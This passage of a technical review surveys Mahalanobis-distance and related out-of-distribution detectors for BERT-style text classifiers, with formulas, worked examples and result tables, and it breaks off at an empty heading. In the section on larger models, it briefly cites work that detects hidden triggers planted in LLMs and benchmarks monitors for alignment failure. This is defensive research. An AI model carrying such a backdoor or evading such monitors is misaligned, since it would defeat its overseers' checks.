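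Suppose a class has its centre at (10, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. An in-domain vector at (20, 0) points in exactly the right direction but scores 100. An OOD vector at (0, 2) points in a completely different direction and scores 104, hardly more, because it is short. Müller and Hein divide each vector by its length before fitting the detector and again at test time:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

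The centre and the in-domain vector both become (1, 0), so the distance between them is zero. The OOD vector becomes (0, 1) and remains far from them.

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of OOD images, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It also helped detect artificial images such as plain black ones, which tend to produce small activations and had often been mistaken for in-distribution images. Detection got worse for three models, including two vision transformers whose vector lengths already matched the Gaussian model.

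Janiak and colleagues made the amount of normalisation adjustable by dividing each vector $h$ by $\lVert h \rVert^\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the vectors unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ normalises them fully. They chose $\beta$ for each model from in-domain data, based on how tightly the classes cluster and how many directions the data occupy locally. The average FPR95 over 12 models was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Normalisation helped less than in Müller and Hein's study, which shows how much the average depends on the selection of models.

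Later image detectors also use normalised vectors. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) normalises the vectors and adds a small constant to the covariance so that its inverse always exists. Kim and Yoon combine the normalised distance with the variance of a vector's distances to all the class centres. An in-domain image is usually close to one centre and far from the rest, which gives a high variance, while an OOD image is often far from all of them. Their method outperformed the other Mahalanobis detectors on all three benchmarks they used.

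Difficult OOD images remain hard to detect despite these improvements. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, on which Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was the best detector for six of eight image models. The lead over the next-best detector was small, at 2.1 points for one model and 2.8 for another. Even the best combination of model and detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images.

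None of these studies tests normalisation on text. It may do little for RoBERTa, whose class centres on CLINC150 differed in length by only about 1%, compared with 6% for the CNN. A CNN that keeps each filter's highest value may also produce longer vectors for longer texts, because a longer text gives each filter more chances of a high value. Normalisation might therefore help the CNN more, perhaps on SNIPS too.

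### Mislabelled queries and related intents

Podolskiy and colleagues found that many of RoBERTa's worst errors on CLINC150 were mistakes in the dataset. The query "give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled OOD, although the assistant has a weather intent. "How old is Jennifer Anniston?" is labelled as a question about the assistant's own age. Such mistakes matter more as detectors improve. At an FPR95 of 7.3%, RoBERTa accepts 73 of the 1,000 OOD test queries. If 20 of those were mislabelled, they would make up more than a quarter of its apparent errors.

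A mislabelled class can make a detection method look much worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a benchmark of scanned documents that used memos as the OOD class, although the model had been trained on memos. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model. Tests on fifteen further RoBERTa models trained on 20 Newsgroups confirmed that the problem also affects text.

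Other errors come from intents that really are similar. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them, and RoBERTa accepted "read my friend's text message" as in-domain. On SNIPS, detection was worse when searching for film screenings was a known intent and searching for creative works was OOD. The model could classify the remaining known intents largely without learning the difference.

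Balachandran found an even harder case in 20 Newsgroups. With the group on Mac hardware as the OOD class, every detector fitted only to in-domain data had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier given the OOD labels reached 0.882 using measurements of how RoBERTa's output vector changes when some attention heads are switched off, so the network did contain information about the new class. Balachandran's explanation is that the useful differences can lie in high-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Shrinkage can only partly correct this.

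## Choosing and combining the layers of BERT

Podolskiy and colleagues' detectors used only the last hidden layer of a network trained on labelled requests. Many companies have in-domain text, such as a log of customer messages, but no labels for it. BERT computes twelve layers of activations for each message, and the best layer for detecting OOD inputs depends on how those inputs differ from the in-domain text. A company rarely knows in advance what the difference will be, so several methods combine all the layers.

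### Layer by layer, without labels

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested BERT Base and RoBERTa Base on two in-domain datasets without using the labels. For the SST film reviews, the OOD inputs were 500 texts each from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI. For CLINC150, they were the dataset's own 1,000 out-of-scope test queries.

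They took one layer at a time and represented each text by either its CLS vector or the average of its token vectors. They then fitted a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the in-domain examples. The table shows the AUROC for some of BERT's layers, where layer 12 is the last.

| Layer | Film reviews, CLS | Film reviews, token average | CLINC150, CLS | CLINC150, token average |
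|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.927 | 0.817 | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| 11 | 0.888 | 0.663 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.554 |
| 7 | 0.858 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.619 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.635 | 0.609 | 0.646 |

For the film reviews, the last layer was clearly best. On CLINC150, the highest score from any layer of either model was 0.646, for the token average in BERT's first layer. RoBERTa's best was 0.599. The CLINC150 scores show no clear trend across layers, so it may not matter much which layer scored highest. A company couldn't count on reaching 0.646, because finding the best layer requires OOD examples.

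The CLS vector did surprisingly well on film reviews, given Devlin and colleagues' warning that it is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues guess that BERT's pretraining on pairs of passages helps, since that task trains the CLS vector directly. RoBERTa, which was pretrained without this task, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.898 with the CLS vector from its last layer.

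### Why the best layer varies

Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that found BERT's lower layers mostly capture surface features such as individual words, the middle layers syntax, and the upper layers meaning. An OOD text should stand out most in the layers that represent whatever is unusual about it.

A detector based on word frequencies and one based on BERT's best layer can miss different OOD queries in CLINC150. The word-frequency detector accepted "can you tell me who sells dixie paper plates", while the BERT detector flagged it. The query's words are familiar because one of the known intents covers orders for things like paper plates. The results were reversed for "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable", which has a familiar form but unusual words. Both detectors accepted "what oil is best for chicken", perhaps because it resembles a request for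 a recipe.

Image networks show a similar dependence. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured each layer of ResNet18, a small convolutional network. Early layers, which capture features such as edges, seemed like good candidates for detecting changes in an image's appearance.

Even after fine-tuning, the last layer is not a safe choice for text. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on about 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, and found that the last layer was rarely the best. For a BERT model trained to recognise emotions, the most useful layers for detecting newsgroup posts differed from those for detecting RTE's sentence pairs. The paper also found that the last layer was usually the best in a vision transformer, so relying on it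 is another practice from image recognition that works poorly for text.

### Twelve distances per text

Xu and colleagues compute a separate Mahalanobis distance in each of BERT's twelve layers and ignore correlations between layers. They use the marginal version of the distance, which needs no class labels. They keep the layers separate because joining a text's twelve vectors would produce one vector of 9,216 numbers, whose covariance matrix would have about 85 million entries, far too many to estimate from CLINC150's 15,000 training queries.

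Each text is now described by twelve squared distances, $M_1(x)$ to $M_{12}(x)$, and a one-class SVM learns how to weight them. It looks for weights $w_\ell$ and a limit $R^2$ such that the weighted sum stays below the limit for most in-domain texts:

$$\min_{w,R,\xi}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\ell} w_\ell M_\ell(x_i) \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

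The variable $\xi_i$ is the amount by which text $i$ exceeds the limit, and a smaller $\nu$ penalizes this excess more heavily. The term $\lVert w\rVert^2$ discourages large weights. A text's OOD score is its weighted sum. As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which all the weights and the limit are zero. A working version must exclude it, for example by requiring the weights to add up to 1.

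Suppose two in-domain texts have squared distances of (700, 800) and (800, 700) in two layers, and an out-of-domain text has (790, 790). The out-of-domain text can't be flagged using either layer alone, because one of the in-domain texts has a larger squared distance, 800, in each layer. With equal weights, both in-domain texts score 750 and the out-of-domain text scores 790, so a limit of 750 separates them.

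The SVM is trained without OOD texts, so it cannot learn which layers help detect them. It can only favour layers where the in-domain distances are rarely very large. The average squared distance of the training texts doesn't distinguish the layers, because it is about 768, the number of dimensions, in every layer.

| AUROC | BERT, film reviews | RoBERTa, film reviews | BERT, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, CLINC150 |
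|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.646 | 0.599 |
| Average of all layers' vectors | 0.818 | 0.910 | 0.629 | 0.571 |
| Twelve Euclidean distances | 0.901 | 0.995 | 0.553 | 0.569 |
| Twelve Mahalanobis distances | 0.933 | 0.998 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis, after masked-word training | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| Mahalanobis, after training against general text | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
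| Mahalanobis, after both | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.844 |

On CLINC150, the twelve Mahalanobis distances beat BERT's best layer by 12 points and RoBERTa's by almost 19. Much of this gain probably comes from the scaling by covariance, because twelve Euclidean distances did worse than the best single layer. The experiment doesn't show how much the additional layers contributed, because Xu and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis distance in a single layer. Their single-layer detectors passed the vectors directly to the SVM. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the scaling hardly mattered, since Euclidean distances already reached 0.995.

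The method takes little compute, with one pass through BERT and twelve distance calculations per text. The twelve covariance matrices contain about 7 million numbers, or 28 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Training on unlabelled text

The methods in the last three rows of the table add training on the in-domain text without needing its labels. In masked-word training, the model continues its pretraining task on this text, predicting hidden words from their surroundings. This improved results on CLINC150 by only one or two points.

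For the other kind of training, Xu and colleagues sampled as many sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books as they had in-domain texts. They then trained the network to distinguish these sentences from the in-domain texts. This helped BERT more than masked-word training did, raising its AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.767 to 0.812. On film reviews, it slightly lowered RoBERTa's nearly perfect score.

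The classifier from this training was itself a poor detector, and its softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.683 for BERT and 0.621 for RoBERTa on CLINC150. An out-of-scope request to an assistant doesn't look much like an encyclopedia sentence, so a classifier trained to detect encyclopedia sentences may well accept it as in-domain. The training was useful because it changed the hidden activations used to compute the Mahalanobis distances.

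RoBERTa reached 0.844 with both kinds of training, compared with the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues obtained with intent labels. If a company can afford to label its messages by intent, doing so would probably help more than finding a better combination of layers.

### Averaging over tokens and layers

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a simpler combination, called Avg-Avg, for classifiers fine-tuned with labels. It averages the vectors $h_\ell^j$ of all $n$ tokens in all $L$ layers:

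$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_\ell^j$$

The detector then computes the usual Mahalanobis distance from this one vector. Chen and colleagues first tried several versions on a RoBERTa Base model trained on SST-2, with 20 Newsgroups as the OOD data.

| Vector used for the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 0.905 |
| Token average, last layer | 0.932 |
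| CLS, average of all layers | 0.943 |
| Token average, first and last layers | 0.987 |
| Token average, all layers | 0.9999 |

Across four in-domain datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.967 for the last layer's CLS vector to 0.993 for Avg-Avg, and FAR95 fell from 17.4% to 3.1%. BERT gained less, about one point of AUROC, and did slightly worse with Avg-Avg on TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic.

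The choice of layers mattered little once there were enough of them. Chen and colleagues used the SST-2 test data to search for the best combination of each size. Results levelled off after about four layers, and the best combination overall, which had seven, beat Avg-Avg by only 0.3 points. Using all the layers is therefore a sensible default.

Avg-Avg mainly improves the detection of background shift. With SST-2 as in-domain data, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976 on IMDB's film reviews and from 0.755 to 0.823 on customer reviews. For semantic shift, it rose only from 0.834 to 0.838 on unfamiliar news categories and from 0.976 to 0.979 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

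To find out what the new vectors contain, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from them. Accuracy improved most for sentence length, from 48.6% with the last CLS vector to 91.3% with Avg-Avg. For verb tense, it rose only from 84.0% to 88.5%. Length may therefore explain much of the success on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer than SST-2's sentences. Chen and colleagues didn't compare texts of similar length, so this is a guess.

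Avg-Avg adds almost no computation, because the classifier computes all these vectors anyway. Like the last-layer method, it needs only one covariance matrix. However, it requires access to every layer's output, which some hosted models don't provide.

### Ranks instead of distances

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also average the layers but replace the Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how central a text is. Their detector, TRUSTED, draws $K$ random directions $u_k$ and projects the layer average $\bar h(x)$ onto each. It then ranks the result among the in-domain texts of the class the classifier predicted. If $F_k(x)$ is the share of those texts with a projection no higher than the new text's, the OOD score is

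$$d_{\text{TRUSTED}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\big(F_k(x),\, 1-F_k(x)\big)$$

Suppose there are ten in-domain texts and two directions. In the first direction, three of the texts lie below the new text and seven above, so the minimum is 0.3. In the second, all ten lie above it, so the minimum is 0. The score is the negative of the average minimum, −0.15. A text in the exact middle in both directions would score −0.5, and one outside the range in both would score 0, however far outside it was.

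Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, varying the random seed and amount of training. Over 1,440 configurations, TRUSTED averaged an AUROC of 0.970, against 0.938 for Mahalanobis distance in the last layer. Its advantage was largest with SST-2 as in-domain data (0.938 against 0.863), but Mahalanobis distance was better on TREC (0.990 against 0.976). With only the last layer, TRUSTED's rank-based score averaged 0.926, so it needed the additional layers to outperform Mahalanobis distance on average.

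In the same experiments, averaging the layers lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.938 to 0.812, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The disagreement remains unexplained. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged vectors may not fit the Gaussian model. Another possible cause is that they estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas Chen and colleagues follow Podolskiy and colleagues' method, which shares one across classes. The appendix to *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* lists 15,056 training texts for the 20 classes of 20 Newsgroups, or about 753 per class, which is too few to estimate an invertible 768 × 768 matrix. But the last-layer distance has the same problem and still worked well on that dataset.

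TRUSTED avoids inverting a matrix, but this saves little time with BERT, because the inversion takes well under a second on a modern computer and happens only once. TRUSTED may need more memory. With 1,000 random directions and 15,000 training texts, it would have to store 15 million projected values.

### Combining scores instead of vectors

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* keeps the layers separate, as Xu and colleagues do, but works with fine-tuned classifiers. It computes an OOD score at every layer, then measures how unusual the series of scores is compared with those of in-domain texts. One option for this second step is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as unusual.

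Combining the layers' Mahalanobis distances with an isolation forest raised the average AUROC from 0.92 for the last layer to 0.94, whereas simply averaging the distances gave only 0.74. Using OOD data to choose the best layer gave 0.95.

The best version took each text's highest cosine similarity to any training text and combined the layers with Colombo and colleagues' rank-based measure. Its average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the best layer chosen with OOD data. A closely related version scored 1.00 on the French datasets, where the isolation forest with Mahalanobis distances reached 0.88. These figures are remarkably high for such a varied benchmark and should be checked independently.

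The final combination step takes between 0.03 and 6 milliseconds per text, depending on the method. Memory can be a bigger problem, because a separate covariance matrix for each of 150 classes in each of twelve layers would contain about a billion numbers and take up more than 4 gigabytes.

### Smoothness between layers

All these methods need in-domain examples to fit the score, but a company that downloads a finished classifier may not have its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) introduced BLOOD for this situation. BLOOD measures how strongly a small change in one layer's vector would affect the next layer's vector.

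If a layer turned a single number $h$ into $3h$, a change of 0.01 in $h$ would change the output by 0.03, and the derivative would be 3. BERT's layers have 768 inputs and 768 outputs for the CLS token, so the derivatives form a 768 × 768 table called the Jacobian, $J_\ell$. BLOOD adds up their squares:

$$\phi_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial (h_{\ell+1})_i}{\partial (h_\ell)_j}\right)^2$$

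A high value means the transformation is less smooth, so the text is treated as less familiar. The idea is that training makes the transformations smoother for in-domain texts and leaves them mostly unchanged for other texts.

Computing almost 600,000 derivatives per layer would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum with $m$ pairs of random vectors $v_i$ and $w_i$:

$$\hat\phi_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i^\top J_\ell v_i\right)^2$$

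The entries of the random vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms in the expanded square average to zero, leaving the sum of squared derivatives. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 pairs of normally distributed vectors, which gives each estimate a random error with a standard deviation of at least 20% of the true value. BLOOD can therefore separate texts reliably only if their smoothness differs by more than that.

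They fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, on eight datasets and used sentences from a general news corpus as OOD inputs. The table shows results for four of the datasets, with BLOOD applied to the transition between the last two layers.

| AUROC | RoBERTa, BLOOD | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | ELECTRA, BLOOD | ELECTRA, MSP | ELECTRA, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
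| SST | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
| TREC | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Patents, 9 classes | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.786 | 0.983 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.720 | 0.775 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.765 | 0.891 |

BLOOD was significantly better than MSP on six of the eight datasets with ELECTRA, but on only three with RoBERTa. Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. BLOOD therefore makes sense mainly when the training data are unavailable. Even then, the company needs some in-domain messages to choose a threshold.

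The number of classes also mattered. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced the patent dataset from nine classes to two, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717, while MSP's rose from 0.786 to 0.932. They think harder tasks force the network to change more, which makes the transformations of OOD texts less smooth as a side effect. MSP benefits from the easier task because fewer in-domain texts are ambiguous.

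BLOOD detected background shift better than the alternatives but was still weak. When a RoBERTa classifier trained on SST was tested on Yelp's business reviews, BLOOD's AUROC was 0.627, compared with 0.594 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.543 for MSP. On unfamiliar newsgroup subjects, BLOOD did worse than MSP, scoring 0.616 against 0.695.

BLOOD stores only the model, but it needs much more computation per text than the other methods. In a straightforward implementation, each pair of random vectors requires at least as much computation as running the layer once. Using fifty pairs for the last transition would then take about four times as much computation as the classifier's pass through its twelve layers. Averaging over all eleven transitions would take more than 45 times as much.

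### Layer choice in larger models

In more recent work on larger models, the best layer or combination of layers has depended on the data. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of LLMs to recognise false answers. The best layer was always in the middle, but its position varied considerably with the dataset and the model. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studied models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same space. The best combination of layers was consistent within a dataset but differed between domains.

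Monitoring every layer avoids having to choose one. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to detect hidden triggers planted in a model. Signs of a trigger appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, in middle to late layers of Qwen and in late layers of Gemma-2. Like Xu and colleagues' method, this one computes one distance per layer and combines them, but it measures the change from one layer to the next. It also ignores correlations between activations, so each layer of Llama-3-8B needs only 4,096 means and 4,096 standard deviations, whereas a full covariance matrix would have almost 17 million entries.

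A single token's activations sometimes work better than the average over tokens. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The last token worked much better than the average, probably because the classification head had used that token during training. But Chen and colleagues found that the average worked better than the CLS token in RoBERTa, even though the CLS token also feeds a classification head. The best choice probably has to be tested for each model.

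Text length can make any of these detectors look better than it is. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a score based on changes across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small LLM. The score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Part of the drop may come from the change in sample, because length matching discards many messages, but a detector that mostly measures length would show such a drop.

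Saghir also found distance scores that ranked hateful and ordinary tweets backwards. A classifier trained on labelled examples used nine measurements of how activations change across layers to recognise hateful tweets, with an AUROC of 0.644. The distance from ordinary tweets, computed from the same measurements, had an AUROC of 0.444, which is worse than chance.

This happens because a group's average squared distance from the in-domain centre is the squared distance of its own centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose ordinary tweets are centred at 0 with a spread of 9, and hateful tweets have a squared centre distance of 2 and a spread of 4. The averages are 9 and 6, so the hateful tweets look more familiar even though their centre is farther away. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC for hateful tweets rose from 0.444 to 0.545, but for spam, where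 the OOD group was more spread out, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment requires labels for the OOD texts, so a deployed detector couldn't use it.

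## Detection before and after fine-tuning

On CLINC150, where the out-of-scope queries closely resemble the in-scope ones, fine-tuning RoBERTa with intent labels worked much better than training it without them. But fine-tuning can make detection worse when OOD texts come from a different source. Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa Base before and after three kinds of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly, and all three kinds of fine-tuning made it worse. For unfamiliar classes of news from the same source, fine-tuning improved detection.

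### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss. For a text whose correct class is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives that class. The loss is 0.69 if $p_y$ is 0.5, and 0.02 if $p_y$ is 0.98. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss. This loss does not measure how the classifier handles texts outside the known classes.

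The second kind, task-adaptive pretraining, starts with three epochs (passes through the training data) of masked-word training on the in-domain text, then continues with ordinary cross-entropy training.

The third kind adds a supervised contrastive loss, which compares texts with each other. Let $z_i$ be the vector of text $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $P(i)$ be the other texts of the same class in the batch. The loss is

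$$\mathcal L_{\text{SupCon}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

The contrastive loss is low when each text is more similar to texts of its own class than to texts of other classes. Suppose a text has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to one text of its class and 0.5 to one text of another class. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the loss is $-\ln\left(e^8/(e^8+e^5)\right)$, or about 0.05. Training then does little to move the two classes further apart.

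Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a different loss for this reason. It directly penalises the squared distance between texts of the same class, and penalises texts of different classes if they are closer than a margin $\xi$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{DM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\ \xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)\right)$$

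Here $M$ is the number of texts in the batch, $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $N(i)$ is the set of texts from a different class than text $i$. The margin is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with positive reviews at 0 and 2 and negative ones at 3 and 4. The margin is 4, from the two positive reviews. The reviews at 2 and 3 are the only pair from different classes with a squared distance below the margin. Their squared distance is 1, so they add a penalty of 4 - 1 = 3.

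Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 7.3% of OOD texts as in-domain after RoBERTa Large was trained with cross-entropy, in tests on four in-domain datasets with OOD texts from other tasks. Adding the supervised contrastive loss raised this to 10.5%, and adding the margin loss lowered it to 1.7%. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. With a version of the margin loss based on cosine distance, the rate was 3.0%, so most of the advantage comes from the form of the loss rather than its distance measure.

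The margin loss helped much less with near-OOD data. Zhou and colleagues held out one class of 20 Newsgroups as OOD data. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.772 to 0.785, and no method they tried in this kind of test reached 0.80.

### Different datasets and held-out classes

Uppaal and colleagues trained each model for ten epochs and used the vector of the first token, RoBERTa's equivalent of CLS. The table shows the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance. The last column is Zhou and colleagues' margin method, which the comparison includes only for 20 Newsgroups.

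| In-domain → OOD | Untouched | Cross-entropy | Masked words first | Supervised contrastive | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups → Multi30K | 0.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
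| 20 Newsgroups → HuffPost news | 0.0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% | – |
| HuffPost news → held-out classes | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% | – |

(The paper's main results table prints the contrastive figures in the cross-entropy row for held-out news, so the last row here uses its epoch-by-epoch results.)

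The model detects OOD texts better without fine-tuning on all eight pairs of different datasets, and often much better. For RTE, the model accepted a quarter of the OOD texts after the best kind of fine-tuning and none without fine-tuning. The margin loss almost eliminated errors on three of the datasets but did worse than plain cross-entropy on three others.

With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for detecting held-out news classes was 0.550 before fine-tuning, which is close to chance, and 0.875 to 0.887 after. Nearest-neighbour distance narrowed the gap, with 0.816 before fine-tuning and about 0.92 after. The pretrained model's vectors therefore contain some information about the new classes, but Mahalanobis distance captures it poorly.

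Shaheen and Mendelson found a similar limit in 2026 with their detector, which uses changes across an LLM's layers. The detector failed on CLINC150, and they attribute this to its features being too coarse to capture the differences between the intents.

Uppaal and colleagues call their method "zero-shot" because it does not update the model's weights. But Mahalanobis distance still uses in-domain texts and their labels to compute the class centres. The labels probably matter little, since all the centres are in almost the same place when the model has not been fine-tuned.

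### From one cluster to many

Two measurements show how fine-tuning rearranges the vectors. Dispersion is the average angle between the centres of two classes. Compactness is the average angle between a text and the centre of its own class, so a lower value means a tighter cluster. The fine-tuned figures were measured after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

| In-domain data | Dispersion, untouched | Dispersion, fine-tuned | Compactness, untouched | Compactness, fine-tuned |
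|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 91.0° | 4.3° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 87.0° | 6.1° | 21.8° |
| HuffPost news | 3.1° | 88.7° | 9.2° | 33.9° |

Before fine-tuning, the newsgroup classes are only 1.5° apart, while a typical post is 4.3° from its class centre. The classes overlap so much that the whole dataset forms a single cluster. Texts from another dataset form a separate cluster, and even a crude distance measure can separate the two datasets.

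The same arrangement makes held-out classes hard to detect, because they belong to the same cluster as the known ones. Uppaal and colleagues measured how much farther OOD texts lay from the nearest class centre than in-domain texts did. For held-out news, the average difference was 0.1° before fine-tuning and 12.2° after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

Fine-tuning on newsgroups splits the single cluster into twenty, roughly at right angles to each other, with wide gaps between them. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the network maps an out-of-domain text towards the known classes but can't match it exactly to any of them, so the text ends up between the clusters it most resembles. That position is still unusual, but it is harder to spot than a separate cluster.

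After one epoch, RTE's sentence pairs were on average 26.6° farther from the nearest cluster centre than newsgroup posts were. After ten epochs the difference had grown to 29.7°, yet detection had got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.961 to 0.945. The errors must therefore come from texts at the extremes, where the two sets overlap. Some sentence pairs probably land inside a cluster, and some newsgroup posts probably lie between clusters, since the classifier mislabels about 14% of the posts.

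The nearest-neighbour results are also consistent with this explanation. Detection with the fine-tuned models got worse once the number of neighbours $k$ reached the size of a class, between 400 and 600 posts. Beyond that point, even an in-domain post's $k$-th neighbour belongs to another cluster. The model without fine-tuning had no such limit.

Tighter clusters don't always improve detection. After ten epochs of contrastive training on IMDB, the positive and negative centres were 168° apart and reviews were 4.2° from their centre. This is close to full neural collapse, which for two classes puts the centres 180° apart. But this model accepted 80.0% of SST-2's sentences as in-domain, more than either of the other two models. SST-2's sentences also come from positive and negative film reviews, so a network that retains little besides sentiment will place them in the same two clusters.

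### Stopping early

Detection of texts from other datasets gets worse as fine-tuning continues. The table shows accuracy on in-domain test data and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance during cross-entropy training.

| | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, accuracy | 79.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| AUROC on RTE | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 93.8% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
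| AUROC on SST-2 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| HuffPost news, accuracy | 74.5% | 84.2% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| AUROC on held-out classes | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.887 |

On IMDB, the nine epochs after the first added only 0.1 points of accuracy but raised the share of SST-2 sentences accepted as in-domain from 25.4% to 61.8%. On 20 Newsgroups, three or four epochs give most of the accuracy with a small loss in detection. On news, accuracy and detection both kept improving.

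Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping. A company can do this without OOD examples by stopping when accuracy on held-out in-domain texts levels off. Early stopping only limits the decline in OOD detection, though, because one epoch of fine-tuning on IMDB already raised the FPR95 from 0.4% to 25.4%.

Softmax confidence (MSP) followed the opposite trend on 20 Newsgroups. With RTE as the OOD data, its AUROC rose from 0.757 after one epoch to 0.833 after ten. Comparing detectors after long training therefore makes MSP look slightly better, although Mahalanobis distance still scored much higher.

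Another option is linear probing, which trains only the classification head. The hidden vectors stay the same, so detection does too. But on 20 Newsgroups, the best probe reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since a linear head has to separate twenty classes whose centres are 1.5° apart. Slow training may also explain part of the gap. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.00001, which is common for a whole transformer but low for a new linear layer.

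### How near perfect is it?

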